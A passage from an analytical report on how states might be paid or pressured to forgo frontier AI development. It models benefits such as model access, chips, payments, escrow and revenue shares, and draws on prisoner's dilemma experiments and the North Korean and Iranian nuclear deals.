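| 10% | 47.4 | 19.84 |

The running example's benefit of 16 is enough if the chips lose at least about 16 percent of their value a year. The 25 percent rate is only an illustration, and the true rate would depend on how fast new chips improve and how long the old ones last. A provider that also withheld spare parts and software updates might raise the rate. An increase from 25 to 50 percent would raise the loss from 69 to 82.

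These figures probably understate how much the provider must offer. They are based on the assumption that the old chips are worth the same to the recipient before and after a breakout, but a state that has broken its promise can use them to train frontier models.

### Conditions on chip exports

The conditions that the United States placed on chip exports in 2026 concern who uses the chips and where they end up. They do not require the importing state to forgo frontier AI, but they show how a supplier can use future deliveries to enforce a rule.

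The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips and applies across linked data centres. Data centres and exporters also have to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

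We can compare this limit with the proposed bans on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days and the less strict limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in more than two and a half years. So under MIRI's definition, a state could break out with an amount of computing power that this rule doesn't restrict.

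Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. Those that do not may face restrictions on future exports. Because the penalty applies to future deliveries, a data centre that already has plenty of new chips would lose less than one waiting for its next shipment.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A recipient could therefore also lose benefits without breaking out, since smuggling by a few private companies could put the whole country's supply at risk.

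The provider's policy can also change quickly. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published less than two years earlier and which, according to the new rule, nobody ever enforced. In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, the most advanced chips it could legally ship to China. It had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A supplier loses such revenue when it withdraws, so its threat to withdraw is harder to believe when it has a choice.

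### Locating chips and switching them off

If the provider could switch off delivered chips remotely, they would become a service rather than a stock, and the loss in the example would rise from 69 back to 90. The measures before Congress in 2026 would not require such a switch. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips had reached forbidden destinations, through inspections, company declarations or signals that reveal a chip's location. These methods could help a provider find its chips but would not disable them.

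Whether the chips can even be located is disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

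Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move the evidence. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the deadline of up to a year after enactment for the first requirements. Belfield's plan for the Secure Chips Agreement is stricter. It would start with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add random audits, and only later introduce features on the chips themselves. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

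*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes chips with an operating licence and a mechanism that disables them if somebody tampers with them. A provider could refuse to renew the licence after a breakout. The design is for future chips, so existing ones without the mechanism would need separate monitoring. Countries might also distrust the licensing system, because a deliberate flaw in it might let one group of countries restrict another's chips in unexpected ways.

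A recipient that fears the provider will disable its chips will value them less. In the running example, the smallest sufficient benefit is 13.58 if the provider can only stop deliveries and 10.44 if it can also disable the chips. An off switch therefore helps the provider only if the recipient values a chip with one at more than about 77 percent of an ordinary chip's value. A government that meant to use the chips in hospitals or power stations might well value them below that.

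### Money and its limits

Money is the easiest benefit to measure. A payment of 16 costs the provider 16, and the recipient can spend it on whatever it values most. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage over goods of equal price. But the recipient can also spend the money on frontier AI. Even if the provider restricts the money to schools, the recipient can move its own school budget to a secret data centre. Export controls on chips would make this harder.

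Payments so far have been small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI technology. A separate American partnership pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, Belfield expected that frontier training in 2030 could require a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions. Neither the bank nor the partnership required recipients to forgo frontier AI, so we can't infer from these sums what price a state would accept.

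The timing of the payments matters as much as the total. A lump sum paid in advance does not deter a breakout (see the second section). Shares in an AI company, one of the options Dennis and colleagues list, do not deter one either if the recipient owns them outright.

### Instalments and escrow

Paying in instalments means the recipient can lose future payments if it breaks out. If the provider pays 16 at the start of each year, a recipient that breaks out just after a payment loses nothing until the next one is due, even if the provider finds out within a week. Monthly payments let the provider stop paying sooner. If it notices the breakout within a month, the net loss rises from 90 to about 97, and the smallest sufficient benefit falls from 10.44 to about 9.95 a year. The improvement is modest because most of the loss comes in later years.

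The provider can do better by putting each payment into escrow, an account that a third party controls until the recipient has met its obligations. Suppose every yearly payment stays there for a year and then goes to the recipient with enough interest to make up for the wait. A breakout now costs the recipient the current payment as well as all later ones, and the condition becomes

(B − δF) / (1 − δ) ≥ G.

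At δ = 0.9, the smallest sufficient B is 9.40. A state that signs intending to cheat immediately would also end up with none of the provider's money.

The recipient could pay a deposit of its own. Let Z be the deposit, which the recipient forfeits if it breaks out, and suppose the account pays it enough interest to make up for having the money tied up. The condition is then

δb / (1 − δ) + Z ≥ G.

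In an earlier example, a state offered 8 a year would sign and then break the deal. Its future net benefits are worth 18, so a deposit of 22 would be enough to keep it in the deal. With a deposit of 40, the provider would only need to cover the cost of restraint. But a poor country may not have the money for a deposit, and a rich one may not trust the account.

Escrow can also protect the recipient from a provider that stops paying, but only if an independent body decides whether a breakout has happened or the forfeited money goes to someone other than the provider. Suppose instead that the provider deposits the money for all future payments at the start and gets back whatever remains if it declares a breakout. If it made a false accusation, it would recover the money but lose the recipient's future restraint. It faced the same choice without escrow, so the condition for it to behave honestly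 is still δs ≥ k.

### Revenue shares

Under a revenue share, the recipient gets a fixed percentage of what the provider earns from AI. If those earnings grow by a rate γ each year, the future payments are worth

B × δ(1 + γ) / (1 − δ(1 + γ)),

as long as δ(1 + γ) is below 1. At δ = 0.9, growth of 5 percent a year raises this from 9 times the current payment to about 17 times.

A revenue share helps most when frontier AI is becoming more valuable. In the earlier investment example, the value of a frontier system started at 15 and grew by 5 percent a year, which made a breakout worth about 179. A fixed benefit of 10 was worth only 100. A revenue share that started at 10 and grew at the same rate as the system's value would be worth about 182, just enough to keep the recipient in the deal. But if each year's delay also raised the starting value of a new system by 5 percent while the cost of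 building one stayed at 30, breaking out would become the better choice three years later.

Revenue can also fall. If the payments started at 16 and shrank by 10 percent a year, the future ones would be worth 68 in total. A recipient that broke out would lose that 68 but save 54 by no longer holding back, so its net loss would be only 14. A guaranteed minimum payment would reduce this risk, but the provider would have to pay it when its AI industry was doing badly.

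The recipient also has to be able to check the accounts, since a company can shift income between subsidiaries or count it in a later year. Dennis and colleagues expect significant resistance to paying from companies and their shareholders, so a government that promised a share of private revenue would probably need a tax to collect it. A later government could repeal that tax, which would add to h.

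### Known quantities and guesses

A deal can combine these benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. The total loss from withdrawal is the sum of the losses on each benefit. If half of the 16 comes as model access and half as chips that lose 25 percent a year, the recipient's net loss is about 73, compared with 90 for access alone and 57 for chips alone.

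The time it takes to stop model access is the best-documented quantity, because the June 2026 cut-off has a public timeline. The cost of giving money is known by definition. For the revenue a developer loses by withdrawing access, there is only a rough estimate from one unnamed executive. Researchers have estimated the cost of computing power for some past training runs, but a state starting from nothing would also need buildings, electricity and staff.

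Estimates of the quantities that matter most to the recipient are still guesses. B is hard to measure even for model access, because it depends on alternatives that change every few months. F and G depend on what a government believes it could achieve with a frontier system, and the government's discount factor is just as uncertain.

The table gives the terms for each benefit. The smallest sufficient B comes from the running example and assumes a breakout gain of 40 for every benefit, although computing power would probably increase that gain more than money would.

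| Term | Model access | Remote computing power | Delivered chips | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit, B | Advantage over the next-best model | Value of the permitted uses; low without engineers | Value of the permitted uses; falls as chips age | Amount paid |
| Provider's cost, k | Computing power for each request, less any fees | Other uses of scarce chips, less any fees | Price of the chips; negative if sold at a profit | Equal to B |
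| Time to stop, once decided | Hours in June 2026 | Probably similar to model access | Immediate for new deliveries; chips in place keep working | Until the next payment is due |
| What the recipient keeps | Older and rival models; saved outputs | Any model it has already trained and copied | The chips, at a declining value | Everything already paid out |
| Effect on breakout gain | Raises it through distillation | Raises it, especially with direct control of the hardware | Raises it, and the chips stay useful after withdrawal | Raises it if the recipient can buy chips and hire staff |
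| Smallest sufficient B | 10.44 | 10.44 | 13.58 at a 25% yearly loss of value | 10.44 in yearly instalments; 9.40 with one year in escrow |
| Best-known quantity | Speed of withdrawal | Cost of some past training runs | Limits in export rules | Cost to the provider |
| Main guess | Value over alternatives | Value to the recipient | Yearly loss of value | Price a state would accept |

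## What experiments and nuclear bargains show

A provider has to guess B, F, G and δ, but an experimenter can set them in a laboratory. Economists have often paid volunteers to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the results show whether people cooperate when the compliance condition holds. Nuclear bargains are more like an AI deal, but there have been few of them, and participants in the two best-known ones still disagree about why they failed.

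### Students and the basic threshold

Experimenters can't make students wait years for a payoff, so after each round a computer randomly determines whether the same two players play another. The probability of another round (the continuation probability) serves as δ, as in the RAND model of the race to AGI. It accounts for h, the risk that the deal ends, but not for impatience.

The substitute is imperfect. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount rate in a laboratory and found that players defected more when they expected the game to last longer. In the theory, only the discount rate should matter.

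Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 undergraduates at New York University play for points worth 0.6 cents each. If both players defected, each got 25 points. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. The probability that a game continued after each round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six treatments in all. Each student stayed in one treatment, played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and got a new random partner after every game.

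With a reward of 32, the general formula from the second section gives a basic threshold for δ of (50 − 32)/(50 − 25), or 0.72. The threshold falls to 0.40 with a reward of 40 and to 0.08 with a reward of 48. Only the treatment with a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 1/2 was below its threshold. Cooperation there fell from 29 percent in the early games to about 5 percent with practice, much as the theory predicts.

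The theory predicted behavior less well above the threshold. With a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 3/4, the compliance condition was met and cooperation was an equilibrium, but students began only 26 percent of their games by cooperating.

### A stricter threshold

The basic threshold assumes that each player is sure the other will cooperate as long as it does. A player who doubts this must also consider its payoff if it cooperates and the other defects. That payoff, 12 in the experiment, does not appear in the basic formula.

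To include it, suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or to defect in every round. The player chooses between the same two strategies. With a reward of 32, the points per round are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 32 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

Against a grim trigger, cooperating brings an average payoff of 32. Against a constant defector, it brings 12 in the first round and 25 afterwards, for a discounted average of 12 + 13δ. Defecting brings 50 − 25δ against a grim trigger and 25 against a defector. With equal weight on both kinds of partner, cooperating is at least as good when

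32 + 12 + 13δ ≥ 50 − 25δ + 25, or δ ≥ 31/38.

That is about 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the basic threshold. At the experiment's 0.75, cooperating averages 26.9 points a round and defecting averages 28.1, so a student with these doubts does better by defecting.

In general, with C, D and P as before and E for the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects, the stricter threshold is

δ ≥ (D − C + P − E) / (D − E).

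Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when it passes this test. The next table compares both thresholds with the students' first-round choices in each game.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Continuation probability | Basic threshold | Stricter threshold | Students cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% |
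| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 85% |

The stricter threshold predicts behaviour better than the basic one. As students gained practice, cooperation fell from 31 to 22 percent in the two treatments that met only the basic threshold, and rose from 47 to 71 percent in the three that met both. Even so, in three of the nine sessions that met both thresholds, students cooperated less in their last game than in their first.

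In the AI bargain, doubt matters more to the provider than to the recipient. A recipient that holds back for a year without receiving the benefit loses 6, while a provider that delivers a benefit of 16 and gets no restraint loses 16. At δ = 0.9, the stricter test raises the smallest benefit sufficient for the recipient from 10.44 to 11.11. If restraint is worth 20 a year to the provider and the benefit is money, the most the provider will pay falls from 18 to 16.4. The range of workable deals shrinks by about 30 percent, mostly because the provider's maximum falls.

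With a benefit of 16, the recipient should comply if it believes there is at least an 11 percent chance that the provider is following a grim trigger, while the provider should pay only if it believes there is at least a 44 percent chance that the recipient is. A provider might reduce its risk by starting with a smaller payment, but a payment too small to deter breakout would be a poor test of the recipient's intentions.

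### Practice and known endings

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 participants in 32 treatments from 15 papers, including their own, to see whether such results hold elsewhere. By their seventh game, 49 percent of players started by cooperating when the basic condition held and 14 percent when it did not. For the stricter condition, the figures were 56 and 16 percent.

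A comfortable margin makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. One treatment combined the reward of 32 points with a continuation probability of 0.95, far above both thresholds. In the seventh game, 60 percent of those players began by cooperating, though that figure comes from only 36 people. The running example would be a harder case, because its breakout gain is four times the recipient's net benefit, and no treatment in the review had a ratio above 2.6.

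Even in games that pass the stricter test, the loss from cooperating with a defector still affects how often players cooperate. Two treatments had the same continuation probability, 0.875, and a fairly similar temptation to defect. When the loss was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation, 86 percent of players cooperated. When it was three and a half times that gain, only about a third did.

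Experienced players respond much more strongly than beginners to the probability that the game will continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to predict cooperation for one set of payoffs at continuation probabilities of 0.105 and 0.895. The higher probability raises predicted cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a player's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth.

The review also supports the earlier argument about known last payments. Experienced players usually cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games of the same expected length with a fixed ending, although one experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no difference. In games with a fixed ending, cooperation tended to collapse in the last rounds but did not usually unravel back to the first. A real deal with a known end might therefore last longer than the strict argument implies.

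### A race between two companies

None of these games mentions AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of volunteers to play rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, rather than using students in a laboratory, and analysed the choices of 338. The participants' average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

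In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then continued with probability 0.8 after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. Players also earned a small amount each round, which was larger if they chose Unsafe.

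A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback, which meant losing everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the ceiling was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the ceiling was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both other treatments.

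The rules help explain why the higher ceiling made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even with a ceiling of 90 percent, so the expected payoff rises to about 99. If both choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7. A single Unsafe choice is therefore very tempting, but two players who each try to stay ahead can end up far worse off than if both had always chosen Safe.

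After the results came in, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also report that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often and players who were ahead chose it less, but the evidence is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, the link is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

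If the pattern is real, it matters for the bargain because the recipient is usually behind. But nobody in the experiment could pay a rival to choose Safe, so a provider can't use the results to estimate how large a benefit would offset the fear of falling behind.

### From volunteers to governments

Students' behavior is weak evidence of how governments will behave. The undergraduates earned about $26 each, knew the payoffs and the continuation probability exactly, and saw what their partner had done after every round. A government deciding whether to break out knows none of this with certainty, and it answers to ministries, companies and voters who want different things. It also can't practice on thirty deals first, so it may resemble a student in the first game, who responded little to how long the game was expected to last, although its advisers can study what happened to other states.

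Governments have some advantages over the students in these experiments. They can negotiate, define violations and send inspectors, while most of the students could only choose a move on a screen. The exact cooperation rates therefore have little value as forecasts. The more general finding, that meeting the basic condition is often not enough, has better support because it holds across different laboratories and payoffs. A provider that relies on this finding would offer more than the minimum needed to meet the condition.

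In the 2011 experiment, a student whose partner had cooperated at the start of one game was also more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even with a new partner. A state offered AI benefits will probably likewise consider how earlier recipients of benefits fared, most obviously North Korea and Iran in their nuclear bargains.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, which included a working reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. In return, the United States promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material. It also promised steps towards normal relations.

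The fuel oil came in instalments, while the reactors were more like a large benefit delivered at the end. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past activities before it received the new reactors' key nuclear parts, and it did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete. Each side therefore held back its most valuable concession until late in the deal.

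That schedule gave North Korea a reason to wait only if it believed the reactors would arrive. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the oil sometimes arrived late too. At δ = 0.9, each five-year delay cuts the present value of a finished reactor by about 41 percent.

North Korea had two ways to break out. It could extract plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods stored at Yongbyon, enough for several weapons. Inspectors were at the site, so the United States would have found out almost at once. Or it could enrich uranium at a hidden site and keep receiving oil while it worked. The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, but the United States concluded in 2002 that North Korea had been secretly pursuing enrichment.

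Detection probably took years, but the international consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries only about six weeks after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It tested a nuclear device in 2006 and five more by 2017. Later talks have not removed its weapons.

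On the American account, North Korea, the recipient, cheated first. In terms of the compliance condition, the threat deterred a breakout that inspectors would see but not one they would miss. North Korea's defenders reply that the United States had already failed to deliver the reactors and normal relations it had promised. On their account, the provider's condition failed first, and North Korea pursued enrichment as a hedge against a partner that might never deliver.

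The delays and the secret work overlapped, so the order of events does not settle the matter. But the plutonium freeze lasted as long as the oil deliveries did, which counts against the idea that no payment could have restrained North Korea. The freeze left the reactor and the fuel rods in place, so North Korea could restart within months. A recipient's ability to restart gives the provider a reason to keep paying, as earlier sections showed, but in this case it also made the end of the deal much more dangerous.

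### Iran and the 2015 agreement

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection by the IAEA in return for relief from American, European and UN sanctions. The relief began on a single day, 16 January 2016, but most of its value came from later trade, so the other parties could still take much of that value away.

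Breaking out of the nuclear agreement would have given Iran a shorter path to a weapon. The agreement capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. The Obama administration estimated that the limits would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. That gave the other parties up to a year to notice a breakout and respond.

The agreement also had an unusually strong way to withdraw UN sanctions relief, known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious violation, the Security Council voted on whether to continue the relief, and sanctions returned unless the resolution passed. Any permanent member could therefore restore sanctions with a veto, so Iran could not count on an ally to protect it. When the European parties used snapback, the process took 30 days.

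The United States was the first to stop keeping its side of the agreement. In May 2018, President Trump announced that it would leave and reimpose its sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Iran was complying at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Iran first exceeded the agreement's limits in July 2019, fourteen months after the announcement. Iran argued that the remaining parties had not done enough to preserve the agreement's benefits. In February 2021, it also ended the extra monitoring that the agreement required.

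These dates fit the compliance condition fairly well. Iran complied while it received the benefits, waited to see whether the Europeans could replace what it had lost, and then broke the limits step by step. The dates are also consistent with a government that had always meant to resume enrichment and took the first good excuse, though such a government would have had little reason to wait fourteen months.

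### Why the agreement failed

Most of the evidence points to the provider's side. Iran offered the same restraint in 2018 as in 2016, but a new American government valued it less, or thought it could get more through pressure. Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. This can count as a failure of the provider's condition, because the government in power no longer thought the restraint justified the benefits it had to provide. From Iran's point of view, it was also an outside risk of the kind that h measures, since nothing Iran did under the agreement had caused it.

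A rival account emphasizes the agreement's planned end. The Congressional Research Service lists the dates on which UN restrictions lapsed: conventional arms in October 2020, missile-related items in October 2023, and all Security Council consideration of the nuclear issue in October 2025. As each date approached, the other parties had less restraint left to preserve by keeping the agreement. This may explain why American critics wanted to leave early, but it does not explain why the five other states stayed.

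The planned end had a clearer effect on snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not use it until 28 August 2025, six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The power would have expired on 18 October and the process took 30 days, so they had about three weeks left to start it. Iran, China and Russia objected that the three European states had stopped meeting their own commitments. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but the other parties replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

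By 2025 the threat had also become much weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Iran's leaders calculated that they had already survived the harshest American sanctions and that the added effect of UN sanctions would be mostly psychological. The United States had already imposed most of the available punishment in 2018, while Iran was complying, so it had little left to impose once Iran stopped.

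A recipient might estimate the risk of an American exit from these two cases. The Agreed Framework operated for about 8.1 years and the Iranian sanctions relief for 2.3 before the United States or its partners stopped the benefits. Both stoppages came less than two years after a new president from the other party took office. If the recipient blamed the United States for both failures, it would expect about one exit every five years, or an h of 0.19. With r = 0.03 and the running example's payoffs, it would comply only if the provider could respond to a breakout within a year. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and the United States would not accept the blame for the first, but a cautious government might still reason this way.

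### Force and the loss of inspection

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The theory of withdrawn benefits does not cover such attacks, but they show that harsher punishment can disrupt monitoring. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first attack. In November 2026, they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium.

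Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but inspectors have never seen it either. They did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

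Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it faces the threat of attack, and has accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. A state that thinks inspection reports help an enemy choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out. But Iran also cut back monitoring in 2021, when it faced sanctions rather than bombing, so a provider that stops benefits without attacking may also lose the ability to monitor the recipient.

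In Benson and Wen's model, expecting a rival to attack can also lead a government to build weapons it would otherwise find too expensive, because they would help it in the war. The rival attacks because it fears that the government is armed. The IAEA cannot say whether Iran has diverted any uranium, so nobody outside Iran can check whether the model describes what happened after 2025.

Attempts at a new bargain have run into the same trust problem. In July 2025, the Arms Control Association reported that Iran wanted a firm guarantee against an American attack before resuming talks. In May 2026, American forces bombed Iran two days after Trump announced that an agreement was imminent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*. The American military called the strikes self-defence. Iran was willing to suspend enrichment, but not for 20 years.

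AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft memorandum that American officials read to journalists in June. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. A waiver is easy to withdraw, which helps the provider deter a breakout. But a later president could withdraw it just as easily without cause, and Iran would then have less to bargain with because it had diluted its uranium. In mid-November, Trump suggested that no deal was necessary.

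### Does nuclear assistance restrain weapons programmes?

The NPT offers technology instead of oil or sanctions relief. States that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager say the treaty is arguably a remarkable success, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They think civilian assistance was an important reason why Egypt did not develop weapons and Ukraine gave up the ones it inherited, but they also credit the protection some states get from nuclear-armed allies.

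Statistical studies suggest the opposite. Benson and Wen summarise work by the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann as finding that outside cooperation and the supply of sensitive nuclear technology strongly influence decisions to develop weapons. In the compliance condition, such help can raise the breakout gain by more than it raises the benefit, because it shortens the path to a bomb.

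The two views conflict less if they concern different kinds of help. A supplier can stop delivering fuel for a power reactor, and the recipient learns little from the fuel about making weapons. A uranium enrichment plant is useful for both power and weapons, and the recipient keeps it. Access to a hosted AI model is closer to the fuel, while delivered chips or training for engineers are closer to the plant.

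The correlation may also have another cause. According to Benson and Wen, Fuhrmann finds that would-be nuclear states are more likely to get help when they and their supplier share a superpower enemy. They also cite studies finding that states with dangerous rivals are more likely to seek weapons. A threatened state may therefore both attract assistance and want a bomb, even if the assistance had no effect on its decision. Researchers can control for measurable rivalries, but not easily for a government's private fears.

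### Which states receive offers

A similar problem arises when judging bargains by how often they fail, because providers do not offer benefits at random. In Benson and Wen's model, the stronger power worries only about a government that strongly wants weapons, and it offers nothing if it knows the government does not. Other states had no need to pay Denmark, but they made large offers to North Korea and Iran because they already feared that those two would build a bomb.

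An invented example shows how misleading the raw record can be. Suppose 20 of 100 states are tempted to build weapons. Without a deal, 60 percent of the tempted states and 2 percent of the others break out. A deal lowers these rates to 40 percent and 1 percent. Providers make deals with 15 of the tempted states and 5 of the others.

| | Number of states | Expected breakouts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
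| With a deal | 20 | 6.05 | 30% |
| Without a deal | 80 | 4.5 | 6% |

States with deals break out five times as often, even though the deals make every state that has one less likely to do so.

The bias can also make a bargain look better than it is. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the NPT, so many members would have kept the treaty's central promise without any assistance. The count of nine nuclear states out of about 40 capable ones includes such members among the successes.

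Dal Bó and Fréchette avoided this problem in the laboratory because students did not get better payoffs for seeming likely to defect. Historians have to compare equally tempted states that did and did not receive an offer. Benson and Wen list South Korea, Taiwan and Libya among the governments that abandoned weapons programmes partway, but these states differed in their allies, enemies and the threats they faced. If an AI provider gave benefits only to the states it feared most, later researchers would have the same problem.
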